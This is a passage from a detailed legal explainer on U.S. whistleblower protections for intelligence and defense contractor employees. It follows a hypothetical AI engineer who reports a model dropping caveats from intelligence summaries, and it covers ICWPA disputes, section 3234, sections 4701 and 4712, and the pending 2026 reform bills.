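In March 2022, Congress sided with the inspectors general by giving the one who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether it is an urgent concern. That December, Congress also removed from the definition the requirement that the activity fall under the director's authority. If the 2019 dispute happened again, the Justice Department could no longer use its own reading of "urgent concern" to justify withholding a complaint. But the White House could still assert executive privilege,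 and the complainant still could not sue to have the complaint forwarded.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next major dispute was about the security directions. In May 2025 an intelligence official filed a complaint with the ICIG that accused Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, of restricting access to a highly classified report for political reasons. It also alleged that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons. In June the acting ICIG, Tamara Johnson, found that the accusation against Gabbard did not appear credible. She could not reach a conclusion about the other allegation.

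The employee wanted to take the complaint to Congress and needed Gabbard's directions to do so. In November 2025, the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, wrote to Gabbard and accused her office of withholding those directions. The dispute became public in early February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported on the letter. That month, Christopher Fox, who had by then become the ICIG, showed a redacted version of the complaint to senior members of Congress, about nine months after the employee filed it.

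Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless. She said the 21-day timetable applied only to complaints an inspector general had found credible, and that she had acted promptly once Fox told her in December that she needed to provide directions. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, argued that the law had required her to send the complaint to Congress much sooner. Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, agreed with the inspectors general that the complaint was not credible and defended how officials had handled it.

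Warner's position is closer to the literal wording of the statute, though Gabbard's matched a common understanding of it. The law set no deadline for Gabbard to give the security directions. The unusual sensitivity of the material may explain some of the delay, since officials had to decide how to move and redact it. But the employee needed those directions from the person the complaint accused, and could not ask a court to make her act sooner.

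Fox also wrote that he would probably not consider the same allegations an urgent concern if they came to him, although Johnson had treated them as one. An AI engineer with a novel complaint could face similar uncertainty about whether it qualifies, because her inspector general may have no comparable case to follow.

The bill that Cotton's Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent to the full Senate in August 2026 would address the delay. The committee says section 306 would require inspectors general to give an employee security guidance within seven days of learning that the employee intends to contact the committees. If the final law lets inspectors general give this guidance without waiting for the agency head, an accused official could no longer hold up a complaint by not answering.

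### Who controls what Congress hears?

Both disputes are part of a constitutional argument older than the ICWPA. Presidents of both parties have claimed authority, as commander in chief and head of foreign relations, to review classified information before it goes to Congress and to withhold some of it. The argument is that someone has to protect secret sources and delicate negotiations, and that an individual employee should not decide alone what is safe to disclose, even to a committee.

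Congress argues that it cannot write laws, set budgets or investigate abuses in intelligence agencies if the agencies choose what it learns. In March 1998 the Senate voted 93 to 1 for a bill that would have let employees take classified evidence of wrongdoing directly to the relevant members of Congress. The Clinton administration considered the bill unconstitutional. The House preferred to send complaints through inspectors general, and its approach became the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA).

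The compromise did not settle either claim. In the act's findings, Congress used a phrase from the secrecy rules to say that it has a "need to know" about wrongdoing in the executive branch. It also stated that no law required employees to get permission before telling the intelligence committees about it. President Clinton signed the act but said that it did not limit his constitutional authority to control the disclosure of classified information to Congress.

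The act requires an employee who goes directly to the committees to get directions on how to contact them, but it does not let the agency head decide whether she may do so. The Gabbard dispute shows how easily the requirement can give the agency head that power when the directions do not come.

The president's argument is strongest when the information could expose a source or wreck a negotiation, and weakest when it concerns misconduct by the officials who want to withhold it. The engineer's complaint is a fairly easy case, because the intelligence committees handle far more sensitive secrets than a model's tendency to drop the word "possible", and she could describe the fault without naming the sources behind the reports.

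No court has settled the argument, and a whistleblower's case is unlikely to settle it because judicial review is barred. The committees can also try to get a complaint by holding hearings, issuing subpoenas, delaying nominations and cutting budgets. They are more likely to do so when the chairman belongs to the party opposed to the president, or when the complaint has already reached the news. The engineer has no such leverage, and if her complaint stalls and she takes the classified examples to a committee without the required directions, she risks her clearance over a constitutional question that Congress and the presidency have left open since 1998.

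## What protects an employee of an intelligence contractor from being fired?

Suppose the engineer moves from the defense contract to her company's contract with the NSA. She finds the same fault in the summaries there and reports it to the NSA's inspector general. Three weeks later the company fires her. If her report was the reason, the manager who fired her violated section 3234 of title 50, which forbids reprisals against people who work for certain intelligence agencies and their contractors. She can ask an inspector general to investigate. But she probably can't sue under that section, and nobody who reviews her case clearly has the power to make the company rehire her.

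### From 1989 to 2018

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets most federal civil servants take a reprisal case to an independent board and then to a federal appeals court. Congress left the intelligence agencies out of that act, and the ICWPA did not fill the gap. In 2010 Congress banned reprisals for complaints to the newly created ICIG, but gave little detail on how to enforce the ban.

For a few years, some contractor employees had stronger rights than the agencies' own staff. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2008 protected employees of all Defense Department contractors, including those at the NSA, and let them take a reprisal case to a jury, as The Intercept (2015) recounted. The 2009 stimulus law did the same for employees of CIA and other intelligence contractors paid with stimulus money. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, Congress widened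 the protection for other contractor employees but removed it for those in intelligence.

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012), on October 10, 2012. He did so because Congress had repeatedly failed to extend the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 to intelligence employees, according to *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012). The directive forbids officials to fire an intelligence employee, or act against her security clearance, as punishment for a protected disclosure. The part about firing does not mention contractors.

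The Director of National Intelligence made the gap explicit in Intelligence Community Directive 120, which tells agencies how to carry out PPD-19. Under the amended version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection* (2016), a contractor's employee could challenge a reprisal against her clearance but not the loss of her job. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, leaked many classified documents to journalists. He said the official channels offered no protection to someone in his position, and he was largely right about protection from being fired for an internal complaint.

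Congress created section 3234 in July 2014 by writing much of PPD-19 into law. It added the intelligence committees to the list of people an employee could safely tell, but again left out contractor employees. Senator Claire McCaskill, who was behind the 2008 protections, introduced bills in 2015 and 2017 to cover them. Neither got out of committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019), although James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, had told McCaskill at a hearing that the first bill should go forward.

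On January 19, 2018, section 110 of Public Law 115-118 added contractor employees to section 3234. The act mainly renewed the government's foreign surveillance powers. The change did not restore the right to a jury trial.

### What the law covers

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (section 3234) currently protects employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees of a "covered intelligence community element". It lists six elements: the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The president can add other agencies or units whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Army intelligence is not on the list, so an engineer who works with Army intelligence analysts might be able to file an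 urgent concern and still have no protection under section 3234.

The section expressly excludes the FBI, but DeVine notes that another part of the 2018 act gave similar protection to employees of the FBI's contractors.

To be protected, an employee apparently needs neither a clearance nor a role in the intelligence contract, as with complaints to the ICIG. On a plain reading, the section also covers uncleared researchers and accountants at a company with an NSA contract.

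To be protected, an employee must take her complaint to someone listed in the statute. In government, she can go to the Director of National Intelligence, the Intelligence Community Inspector General, or the contracting agency's head, inspector general, or supervisors responsible for the subject of the complaint. In Congress, she can go to either intelligence committee or any of its members. At her company, she can go to a supervisor in her direct chain of command, another supervisor responsible for the subject, or the head of the company.

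Congress built up this list in stages. The 2018 version did not include supervisors, so an engineer was not protected if she first raised a problem with her own manager, as most people would. An amendment in March 2022 added supervisors in her chain of command and at the contracting agency. Another in December 2022 added the company's own responsible supervisors and its head. In December 2024, Congress also named the inspectors general of the covered elements. This probably removed a doubt about agencies such as the NSA, which have their own inspector general but also belong to a department that has one. The official text showed no later amendment as of April 2026.

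A company's ethics hotline is not on the list. Agency heads may designate someone to receive disclosures, but the statute does not clearly give the head of a company the same power. A compliance officer might count as a supervisor responsible for the subject, but an outside firm that answers the hotline probably would not. The engineer would be safer if she also sent the same unclassified message to her manager.

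The disclosure must also be lawful. An employee who shows classified summaries to an uncleared manager loses the protection, even if the manager is on the list of people who may receive disclosures. For disclosures to the intelligence committees, Directive 120 requires employees to follow the ICWPA's procedures. Section 3234 lists the committees and their members without mentioning those procedures, so an employee who gives a member only unclassified facts has a good argument that she doesn't have to go through an inspector general. But the officials who would judge her case may follow the directive.

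### What she can report

The employee must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of several kinds of wrongdoing. A violation of any federal law, rule or regulation qualifies, including another employee's unauthorized access to secrets. Mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" also qualify. She does not have to show an urgent concern, and the problem need not involve an intelligence activity.

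Until March 2022, the law protected contractor employees who reported "gross mismanagement", while an intelligence agency's own staff needed to report only "mismanagement". Congress then removed the word "gross" for contractor employees. In civil service cases, gross mismanagement means a decision or failure to act that creates a substantial risk of serious harm to the agency's mission. The statute does not define "mismanagement" on its own. If the official in charge of the NSA program had seen test results showing that the model dropped warnings from a third of its summaries, and had done nothing, the engineer could reasonably call that mismanagement. She would have a weaker case if the official had read the results and added a human check.

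A danger to health or safety must be "substantial and specific." A general fear that AI will make intelligence work less careful is not specific. Records showing that AI summaries presented a doubtful report about a building as firm, shortly before officers chose targets in the area, would come much closer to meeting that standard.

The March 2022 amendments also protect employees who use the ICWPA route, testify in someone else's case or cooperate with an inspector general. Under the amendments, a disclosure can be protected even if the employee made it aloud, while off duty, to a person who took part in the wrongdoing, or in the normal course of her duties. This last rule is useful to AI safety staff, because a company could otherwise argue that a researcher who reports a dangerous fault is only doing her job.

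The law forbids reprisals by dismissal, suspension, demotion, transfer, a poor performance review, a decision about pay or bonuses, the withholding of a promotion, or any other significant change in duties or working conditions. Since 2022, it has also forbidden managers to threaten any of these penalties. Moving the engineer from the NSA project to routine customer support could therefore violate the law even if she kept her salary.

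### When the agency wants her off the program

Government agencies prompt many of the decisions their contractors make about staff. Under subsection (c)(2), a company may not carry out a reprisal even if an agency official requests it, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" and within the official's authority.

Suppose the NSA's program manager learns of the engineer's complaint, phones her company and says he would prefer somebody else. The company wants him to renew the contract, so it takes her off the program. The phone call does not excuse the company, because he expressed a preference that it was free to refuse.

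Now suppose the NSA's contracting officer, who can give binding instructions under the contract, orders the company in writing to remove her by Friday. If the contract allows such an order, the company must comply, and doing so does not violate section 3234.

The order concerns only the program. If the company has unclassified work she could do and fires her anyway, that is the company's own decision, and the exception should not cover it. The company might answer that it hired her for this one contract and has no other opening. An investigator would then want to know what the company did with other engineers whose projects ended.

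The law is less clear about what happens to the official who gave the order. Since March 2022, the ban has applied to agency employees as well as to the company's managers, and it covers people with the authority to direct someone else's personnel action. On one reading, no official has authority to order a reprisal, so a retaliatory order can never meet the terms of the exception, and a company would have to guess at an official's motives before obeying a binding instruction. On the opposite reading, the exception makes the removal lawful for everyone, and an official could punish a whistleblower by putting the demand in the right form. The statute does not define "nondiscretionary directive", and no known court decision interprets the phrase in this section.

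The engineer should ask the company whether it was acting on an order, who gave the order, and whether it required the company to fire her or only to remove her from the program. She may not get a full answer if the order is classified, but an inspector general can ask for one. The agency could also remove her by suspending her clearance, which falls under a separate law, section 3341(j) of title 50.

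### The inspector general's investigation

Congress left the president to enforce section 3234. Since March 2022, Congress has required the president's procedures to match those for civil servants' reprisal cases as closely as possible. The main procedures still come from PPD-19 and a 2019 statute on review panels.

The engineer first reports the reprisal to the inspector general of the NSA, the agency her company works for. ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections* lists contractors among those who can be protected from personnel actions as well as clearance actions, so Directive 120's older limit should not stop her.

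The inspector general has to decide whether the engineer made a protected disclosure and whether it contributed to her dismissal. In civil service cases, an employee can often show that it contributed by proving that the person who fired her knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. The three-week gap would help the engineer here. If her disclosure did contribute, the next question is whether the employer would have fired her anyway. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *External Review Panel Procedures* require "clear and convincing evidence" of this, a demanding standard. But the procedures put that burden on "the agency" and do not explain how it works when a private company fired the employee.

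An inspector general who finds a reprisal can recommend a remedy to the head of the agency. Under PPD-19, the remedy may include reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees and compensatory damages, as far as other laws allow. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but may reject it.

These remedies were designed with government employees in mind. The director of the NSA can give an NSA analyst her job back, but the engineer's employer is a private company. Section 3234 forbids the company's managers to punish her but gives the director no express power to make the company rehire her or pay her lost wages. The director could still pressure the company, for example by raising the matter when the contract comes up for renewal. A company that depends on the NSA for much of its income would probably listen, but a large AI company with hundreds of millions of commercial users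 might not, especially if the NSA needed its model.

### The External Review Panel

If the engineer loses, or if the agency head refuses to act, she can ask the ICIG for an External Review Panel, three inspectors general who re-examine the case. She must ask within 60 days of the agency's final written decision. Her request must identify the mistakes she thinks the first investigators made and explain how those mistakes harmed her. The ICIG can accept a late request and may ask her to show good cause for the delay.

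The ICIG does not have to convene a panel. Under the procedures, he looks for a factual or legal error serious enough to have changed the result, important evidence that was not available earlier, or a change in the law. He can also grant a review for reasons of fundamental fairness. He must decide within 90 days of having a complete record. If he has a conflict of interest, a computer program picks another inspector general at random to handle the request.

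A computer also picks the other two members of the panel from a list of 11 inspectors general. The inspector general whose agency made the original decision cannot take part. This matters for independence, because an NSA investigator who clears an NSA contractor is judging one of his agency's own suppliers. The panel may hear witnesses or work only from the files, and it has 270 days to finish. It upholds the first decision unless it finds a serious error, important new evidence or an injustice.

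A panel can only recommend a remedy. For a government employee, the 2019 statute, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, mentions a return to the position the person would have held without the reprisal. For anyone else, including a contractor's employee, the panel may recommend "such other action" as it considers appropriate. It could perhaps propose that the agency negotiate a settlement with the company, but the employee is not guaranteed any remedy.

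The agency head then has 90 days to consider the recommendation and report what he did about it. If he doesn't report back, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the president. The ICIG must also send the intelligence committees a yearly report on the panels' recommendations and the agencies' responses. Because these committees write the agencies' budgets, an agency head who ignores a panel may have to explain why to them.

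If everyone used all the time allowed, the engineer would wait more than 15 months from the day the ICIG had a complete record. That does not include the first investigation, for which neither PPD-19 nor section 3234 sets a deadline. She generally cannot ask for a panel until that investigation is over, so an inspector general who never finishes it can keep her from getting one.

### Can she sue?

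A CIA officer who used the name James Pars was deputy chief of a base in a war zone. He complained that his chief was endangering staff, partly by travelling through areas under fire for shopping and social visits. The CIA sent Pars home early. According to Just Security's *New Ruling Shows How Few Options There Are for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, he met the inspector general's office twice in 2015 about his reprisal complaint but alleged that the office never investigated it.

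Pars sued in December 2016 under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court order an agency to do something the law requires. Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the case on February 28, 2018. He wrote that courts may not create a right to sue that Congress has not provided, "no matter how desirable that might be as a policy matter", as quoted in Government Executive's *Judge Rejects CIA Whistleblower’s Bid for the Right to Advance His Case* (2018). PPD-19 could not help Pars either, because its last paragraph states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

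DeVine places the 2014 law's bar on private lawsuits in the part about clearances, and section 3234 contains no such bar. Just Security's description of the law as explicitly ruling out private lawsuits is therefore too broad. The engineer could argue that Congress left room for a suit against her company, which is not part of the government. But federal courts seldom infer a right to sue that a statute does not state, and Congress told the president to enforce the section, which suggests that it intended a different method of enforcement.

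Other rulings are not very encouraging. In *Blaney v. Gonzalez* (2021), a man told the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland that NSA employees had withdrawn a job offer because he had complained about them. The court held that civil service law prevented it from reviewing an intelligence agency's personnel decisions. This reasoning does not apply directly to the engineer, because that law governs federal employment and she works for a company.

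An employee of an intelligence contractor would also struggle to force an inspector general to act. In May 2026 a federal court in Washington dismissed such a case brought by Floret Ikome, a former employee of a contractor at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to HRD's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* (2026). His case did not involve intelligence, where judges tend to be even more cautious.

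No known decision has allowed an employee to bring a private suit under section 3234. The engineer may have claims under other federal or state laws, depending on what she reported and where she worked.

### Should courts hear these cases?

Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, argued in 2015 that the government had no straightforward authority over whether a company could fire a whistleblower, because a contractor "isn't working for the government". Congress partly addressed this in 2018 by making such reprisals illegal. Litt's point still helps explain why the remedies are weak, but it is a poor argument against letting whistleblowers sue, because courts regularly order private companies to compensate people they have fired illegally.

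Secrecy is a better reason for keeping these cases out of court. If the company said it had fired the engineer because her tests were wrong, a court might have to examine the classified field reports to decide who was right. Lawyers on both sides would want to see them, and a jury might too. An employer or agency might also settle a weak claim to avoid risking exposure of a secret program. Inspectors general already have cleared staff and secure offices, and PPD-19 relies on them to be independent, according to Just Security.

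Critics answer that Congress has already tried protecting some of these workers. Shanna Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, told The Intercept that the rights some intelligence contractors had between 2008 and 2012 led to neither a flood of lawsuits nor more leaks. A council of federal inspectors general had proposed permanently giving all government contractors' employees the same protection. The article did not include a count of the cases, and a lack of lawsuits could mean that few employees knew they could sue. Still, those years are the most direct evidence available, and they do not support the predictions of harm.

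The critics also doubt that inspectors general deserve so much trust. Just Security cited several who had been accused of reprisal or of mishandling reprisal cases, although a later Defense Department analysis contradicted the finding against one of them. A judge has no stake in an agency's reputation and can order a company to pay.

Federal judges handle classified evidence in criminal trials under a 1980 law that lets them replace some of it with unclassified summaries. No equivalent law covers civil suits, but many reprisal cases would need little classified evidence. The engineer could show a jury her past performance reviews, the date of her complaint and the emails in which her managers discussed firing her. If the company replied that her tests were wrong, the court would need a way to examine them without revealing what the NSA's analysts had been reading.

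## What protects an employee of a defense contractor?

The engineer would have much stronger rights if the company had fired her over its defense contract instead of its NSA contract. Section 4701 of title 10 lets the Defense Department order a contractor to rehire a whistleblower and pay her lost wages. If the department refuses or takes too long, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. But the section excludes intelligence work, so her rights may depend on which analysts read the summaries.

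Congress passed the first version in 1986 and has broadened it several times. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the section once covered only reports of a "substantial violation of law" related to a contract. In 2008 Congress added reports of gross mismanagement, waste and dangers to the public, and gave employees the right to sue. In 2013 it extended protection to subcontractors' employees and to complaints made inside the company.

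### What she can report, and to whom

The section protects employees of the Defense Department's contractors, subcontractors and grantees. On a plain reading, it covers even employees who have no clearance and don't work on the contract, such as a researcher at headquarters. An AI company may count as a subcontractor if its model reaches the military inside another firm's product, as Claude did in Palantir's Maven. It is less clear whether the section covers companies whose only deals with the department are other transaction agreements, which are flexible and commonly used for prototypes.

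The engineer must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of gross mismanagement of a defense contract, a gross waste of the department's money, an abuse of authority relating to a contract, or a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to such a contract, including during bidding or negotiation. An abuse of authority means an arbitrary use of power that is inconsistent with the department's mission or the success of the contract.

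Congress removed the word "gross" from section 3234 but kept it in section 4701, so the engineer's complaint about the missing words is harder to fit under section 4701 than under the intelligence law. One officer's liking for a flawed tool is probably not gross mismanagement. She would have a much better argument if the program's managers had test results showing that a third of the summaries lost their warnings and still told units to stop reading the originals.

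She can also report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and the text does not require the danger to be connected to a contract. Suppose the researcher finds that a commercial model gives usable help with making a biological weapon. His warning could be a protected disclosure under section 4701 even if it is not an urgent concern, as long as his company is a defense contractor and his evidence is specific enough.

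The list of recipients is longer than the one for intelligence contractors. The engineer can go to any member of Congress, a representative of any congressional committee, an inspector general, or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. She can also go to Defense Department employees who oversee or manage the contract, the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies, or a court or grand jury. At the company, she can tell any manager or employee whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

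A compliance officer fits that last description. The employee's own manager may not, because section 4701 doesn't list supervisors in general. If the company's code of conduct makes every manager responsible for dealing with misconduct, she could rely on that. The officer in charge at her site may not qualify either, since he uses the model and may have no part in managing the contract. She told him first, as most people would, so she should repeat the complaint to the official who checks the company's work under the contract or to an inspector general.

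None of these people gains a right to see classified information. Congress stated in the 2013 act that its changes created no new right to disclose it, so the usual limits on sharing the summaries still apply.

### The investigation and the order

The company may not dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee because of a protected disclosure. If it does, she has three years to file a reprisal complaint with the Defense Department's inspector general. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege a violation of the section, or repeats one she has already taken to another court or agency. The inspector general may not reveal information about her without her consent unless another federal law provides for it or the investigation requires it, as it usually will when an investigator has to ask the company why it fired her.

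The inspector general has 180 days to report his findings, and the employee can agree to extend this by up to another 180. The report goes to her, the company and the head of the agency, who then has 30 days to decide whether the company retaliated. If it did, the agency head can order the company to undo the harm, reinstate her with back pay and other compensation, and pay her legal costs. He can also consider disciplining any department official involved.

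The agency head can choose among these remedies, so a finding in the engineer's favor does not guarantee reinstatement. If the company ignores an order, the agency head must go to court to enforce it, and the engineer can join that suit or bring her own. The court can add exemplary damages to punish the company, beyond compensation for the engineer's losses. The company has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Section 3234 does not expressly give the director of the NSA comparable power over a contractor.

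### The right to sue

The engineer can sue the company once the agency head denies relief. She can also sue if the agency head has issued no order 210 days after she filed her complaint, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. As the law is written, she should be able to sue even if the inspector general dismisses her complaint without a full investigation.

Suppose the company fires her on March 1, 2027, and she files a complaint on April 1. The inspector general's report is due by September 28. If the agency head has issued no order by October 28, she can go to federal court. If she agrees to the longest extension, she has to wait until 30 days after it ends.

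The court hears the case "de novo", meaning it decides the facts afresh instead of checking whether the agency made a mistake. Either side can ask for a jury. The inspector general's findings and an order denying relief are admissible as evidence, so a weak investigation can still hurt the employee in court.

She has two years to sue from the date she becomes entitled to do so. In the example, it is safest to assume that the deadline is October 28, 2029, even if the inspector general is still working on the case. An employee who waits for a late report could lose her chance of a trial.

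Under the current text, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive the "rights and remedies" in section 4701, but it is less certain that this protects the right to go to court. Many technology companies ask new employees to agree that a private arbitrator will decide any dispute. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that such an agreement could apply to a claim under section 4701's counterpart for civilian contracts. An AI company's employee might therefore have to present their case in private, without a jury.

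The department must ensure that contractors tell their employees about these rights in writing. An engineer who doesn't remember such a notice may find it in the papers from her first week, among the forms about benefits and secrecy.

### Who has to prove what?

Section 4701 uses the rules of proof in section 1221(e) of title 5, which governs civil servants' cases. The employee has to show that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the reprisal, but not that it was the main reason. The company can then avoid liability only by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing if she had said nothing. That is a heavier burden than the usual civil standard, which requires a party to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

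Suppose the engineer reports the missing words to the inspector general on June 1. Her manager finds out on June 4 and fires her on June 25, saying the company needs to save money. His knowledge of the report and the short time before he fired her would normally be enough to show that the report contributed to the firing.

The company then produces an April budget that lists her job and four others to be cut, and records showing that all five people were gone by July. This could well be clear and convincing evidence, because the company chose her job before she complained and treated the others the same way. If the April budget named no jobs and the other four engineers stayed, the company would have only a plausible explanation and would probably lose. Judges in civil service cases also ask whether the people who made the decision had a motive to retaliate, as a manager might if their bonus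 depended on the contract.

The inspector general, the agency head and the court must all apply the same burdens of proof. An investigator who closes a case merely because the company offered a reasonable explanation has applied the wrong test.

### Contracts with civilian agencies

AI companies also sell to civilian agencies. Their employees can file reprisal complaints with the agency's inspector general under section 4712 of title 41, which covers federal contracts and grants generally. Someone whose company supplies a model to the Energy Department, for example, would file with that department's inspector general. Section 4701 covers NASA's contractors instead. Congress enacted section 4712 in January 2013 as a four-year pilot program and made it permanent in December 2016.

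The civilian law, in Title 41 (*Public Contracts*) of the U.S. Code, closely follows section 4701, the defense law, with the same kinds of recipients, deadlines, burdens of proof and remedies. Unlike the civilian law, the defense law has since December 2024 required the agency head to notify the employee and the inspector general in writing of the decision and any later change to it. An employee waiting for a decision from a civilian agency should therefore keep her own count of the 210 days.

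### The intelligence exclusion

Subsection (e) of section 4701 and subsection (f) of section 4712 remove much of this protection from intelligence work. Both laws exempt the intelligence agencies. They also do not protect a disclosure by an employee of a company that contracts with an element of the intelligence community if the disclosure relates to an activity of such an element, or if the employee discovered the information while providing contract services to one.

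An AI company might work for both an Army supply depot and the NSA. If one of its engineers at the depot learns that it billed the Army for tests it never ran, she can report this under section 4701, because the billing is unrelated to the NSA contract. If she discovers the false bills while working at the NSA, the exclusion applies, even though the bills do not concern intelligence. It also applies if she finds evidence of a fault in an NSA system while working at the depot.

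Employees of a company without an intelligence contract could argue that the exclusion does not apply to them. OpenAI's agreement with the department leaves out intelligence agencies, so its engineers could make this argument if the company had no separate contract with any of those agencies. But they may not know whether such a contract exists, because the company's relationship with an intelligence agency can be secret.

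The exclusion covers all 18 elements of the intelligence community, but section 3234, which was supposed to fill the gap, lists only six. A separate law protects employees of the FBI's contractors. That leaves 11 elements, including the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. An employee of a contractor for one of these 11 can fall outside both section 3234 and the law that contains the exclusion, unless the president has added that element to section 3234.

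This could happen to the engineer if her analysts belong to Army intelligence and that branch holds the contract. She may be able to send an urgent concern to the ICIG, but if the company fires her for it, the exclusion removes her protection under section 4701, and section 3234 does not name Army intelligence. If a more general Army office awarded the contract, she could argue that her company was not an intelligence contractor. No one should have to find out who signed a contract before reporting a dangerous fault, but she would be wise to do so because her protection under these laws may depend on it.

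Congress added both exclusions in January 2013, in the same act that strengthened the other protections. The official notes give no reason for the change. It came less than three months after President Obama issued PPD-19, which suggests that lawmakers wanted intelligence cases handled under that directive rather than in court, presumably to protect secrets. But PPD-19 did not stop companies from firing their employees for whistleblowing, a gap that lasted until 2018.

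### What the Senate's bill would change

Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Chuck Grassley have been trying to remove the exclusions. They introduced the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* in March 2025, and a Senate committee approved an amended version that December. On May 21, 2026, the Senate passed a successor, S. 4631, by unanimous consent, which means that no senator objected.

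The text in the Congressional Record (2026) strikes both exclusions. An engineer on an NSA contract could then file with the Defense Department's inspector general under section 4701, and an engineer on a CIA contract could use section 4712. Both could obtain a binding order against the company and, if that failed, a trial. The change would also close the gap between two laws that leaves out engineers who work for Army intelligence.

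The bill would leave section 3234 in place, so an NSA contractor's employee could still use that section, which has a lower threshold for mismanagement and expressly protects complaints to her direct supervisors. She would gain the stronger remedies only for disclosures that also met the terms of section 4701.

The bill's new definition of a "protected individual" oddly lists intelligence agencies among examples of contractors, although they are normally the customers. A court might have to decide whether the definition covers some of the agencies' own staff. The repeal of the exclusions matters much more to an AI company's employees, because they already work for a contractor.

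The bill would also protect people who refuse an order that would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation related to a contract. For example, a manager might tell the engineer to sign a false record of a safety test that a regulation requires. Today, section 4701 would clearly protect her only after she reported the order to someone on the list. Under the bill, the company could not fire her for refusing to sign.

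The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release on the vote, *At Peters’ Urging, Senate Passes Peters & Grassley Bipartisan Legislation*, describes this as protection for refusing an action that employees "believe is illegal". The text is narrower, because the new clause on refusals does not mention belief. An employee who discloses information needs only a reasonable belief, but a company could argue that one who refuses an order is not protected if she misread the law. That is a serious risk in military AI, where the rules are new and she may not be allowed to see all of them. She would be safer if she also reported the order.

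The bill also removes the exception for an official's "nondiscretionary directive" from both contractor laws, sections 4701 and 4712. Section 3234 contains the same exception. The bill states that no executive branch official has authority to request a reprisal, and it lets the agency head propose discipline for an official who requests one.

But the bill would leave the same exception in section 3234(c)(2). Suppose an NSA contracting officer orders the company to remove the engineer because she complained. The company might have a defense under section 3234 and none under section 4701. She would rely on section 4701, and the company would have to decide whether to obey an order that could expose it to a lawsuit. It could not always tell a retaliatory order from a legitimate one, particularly if the officer said the reasons were classified.

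S. 4631 would prevent employees from waiving the "rights, forum, and remedies" in the two laws, including through an agreement signed before a dispute began. The important addition is "forum," which protects the right to have a court hear the case. The 2025 bill as introduced also had a sentence declaring arbitration terms in such agreements unenforceable. The 2026 text omits it, but the remaining words should still let an AI company's employee choose a jury over a private arbitrator.

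The bill expressly covers former employees who made their disclosures before they left. It also treats contractors themselves as protected individuals, which might help a small AI firm that loses a subcontract after reporting a larger firm. It would be less useful to a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, since it allows lawsuits against contractors and grantees, not the government.

The bill does not specify how a court should handle classified evidence. If the engineer's case depended on what the NSA's analysts had read, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep information out of a civil case when disclosure would endanger national security. The judge sometimes has to dismiss the case as a result. The bill would therefore help most when an employee could prove her case without secret evidence.

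### The House's version

The House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on July 20, 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) for that day shows that the bill shares the Senate's provisions on refusing unlawful orders, requests from officials and arbitration. It leaves both intelligence exclusions in place and omits the Senate's references to intelligence agencies. It would therefore expand the rights of an engineer whose complaint about a supply depot's software already came under section 4701, but not those of an engineer with a complaint about an NSA program.

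The two members who spoke, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, supported the bill, and neither mentioned intelligence contractors. Burlison cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. This is some evidence for the bill as a whole, but it isn't specific to classified work. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted that the House had left out intelligence contractors and that the two chambers would have to resolve their differences before the president could sign a bill.

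The House returned to the subject on November 30, this time with the Senate's bill, S. 4631. The schedule in Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) listed the bill "as amended", under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but did not describe the amendment. The House may have replaced the Senate's text with its own from July, which would restore the exclusions.

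According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill Held for Later* (2026), the chair ruled that S. 4631 had won the voice vote, but postponed the final decision after Representative Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin objected that too few members were present. Grothman had brought the bill to the floor himself, so his objection doesn't suggest he opposed it. Members often make this objection to get a recorded vote, as Burlison did in July with a bill he supported on disclosing federal projects that run late or over budget. No later vote on S. 4631 had been reported as of early December 2026.

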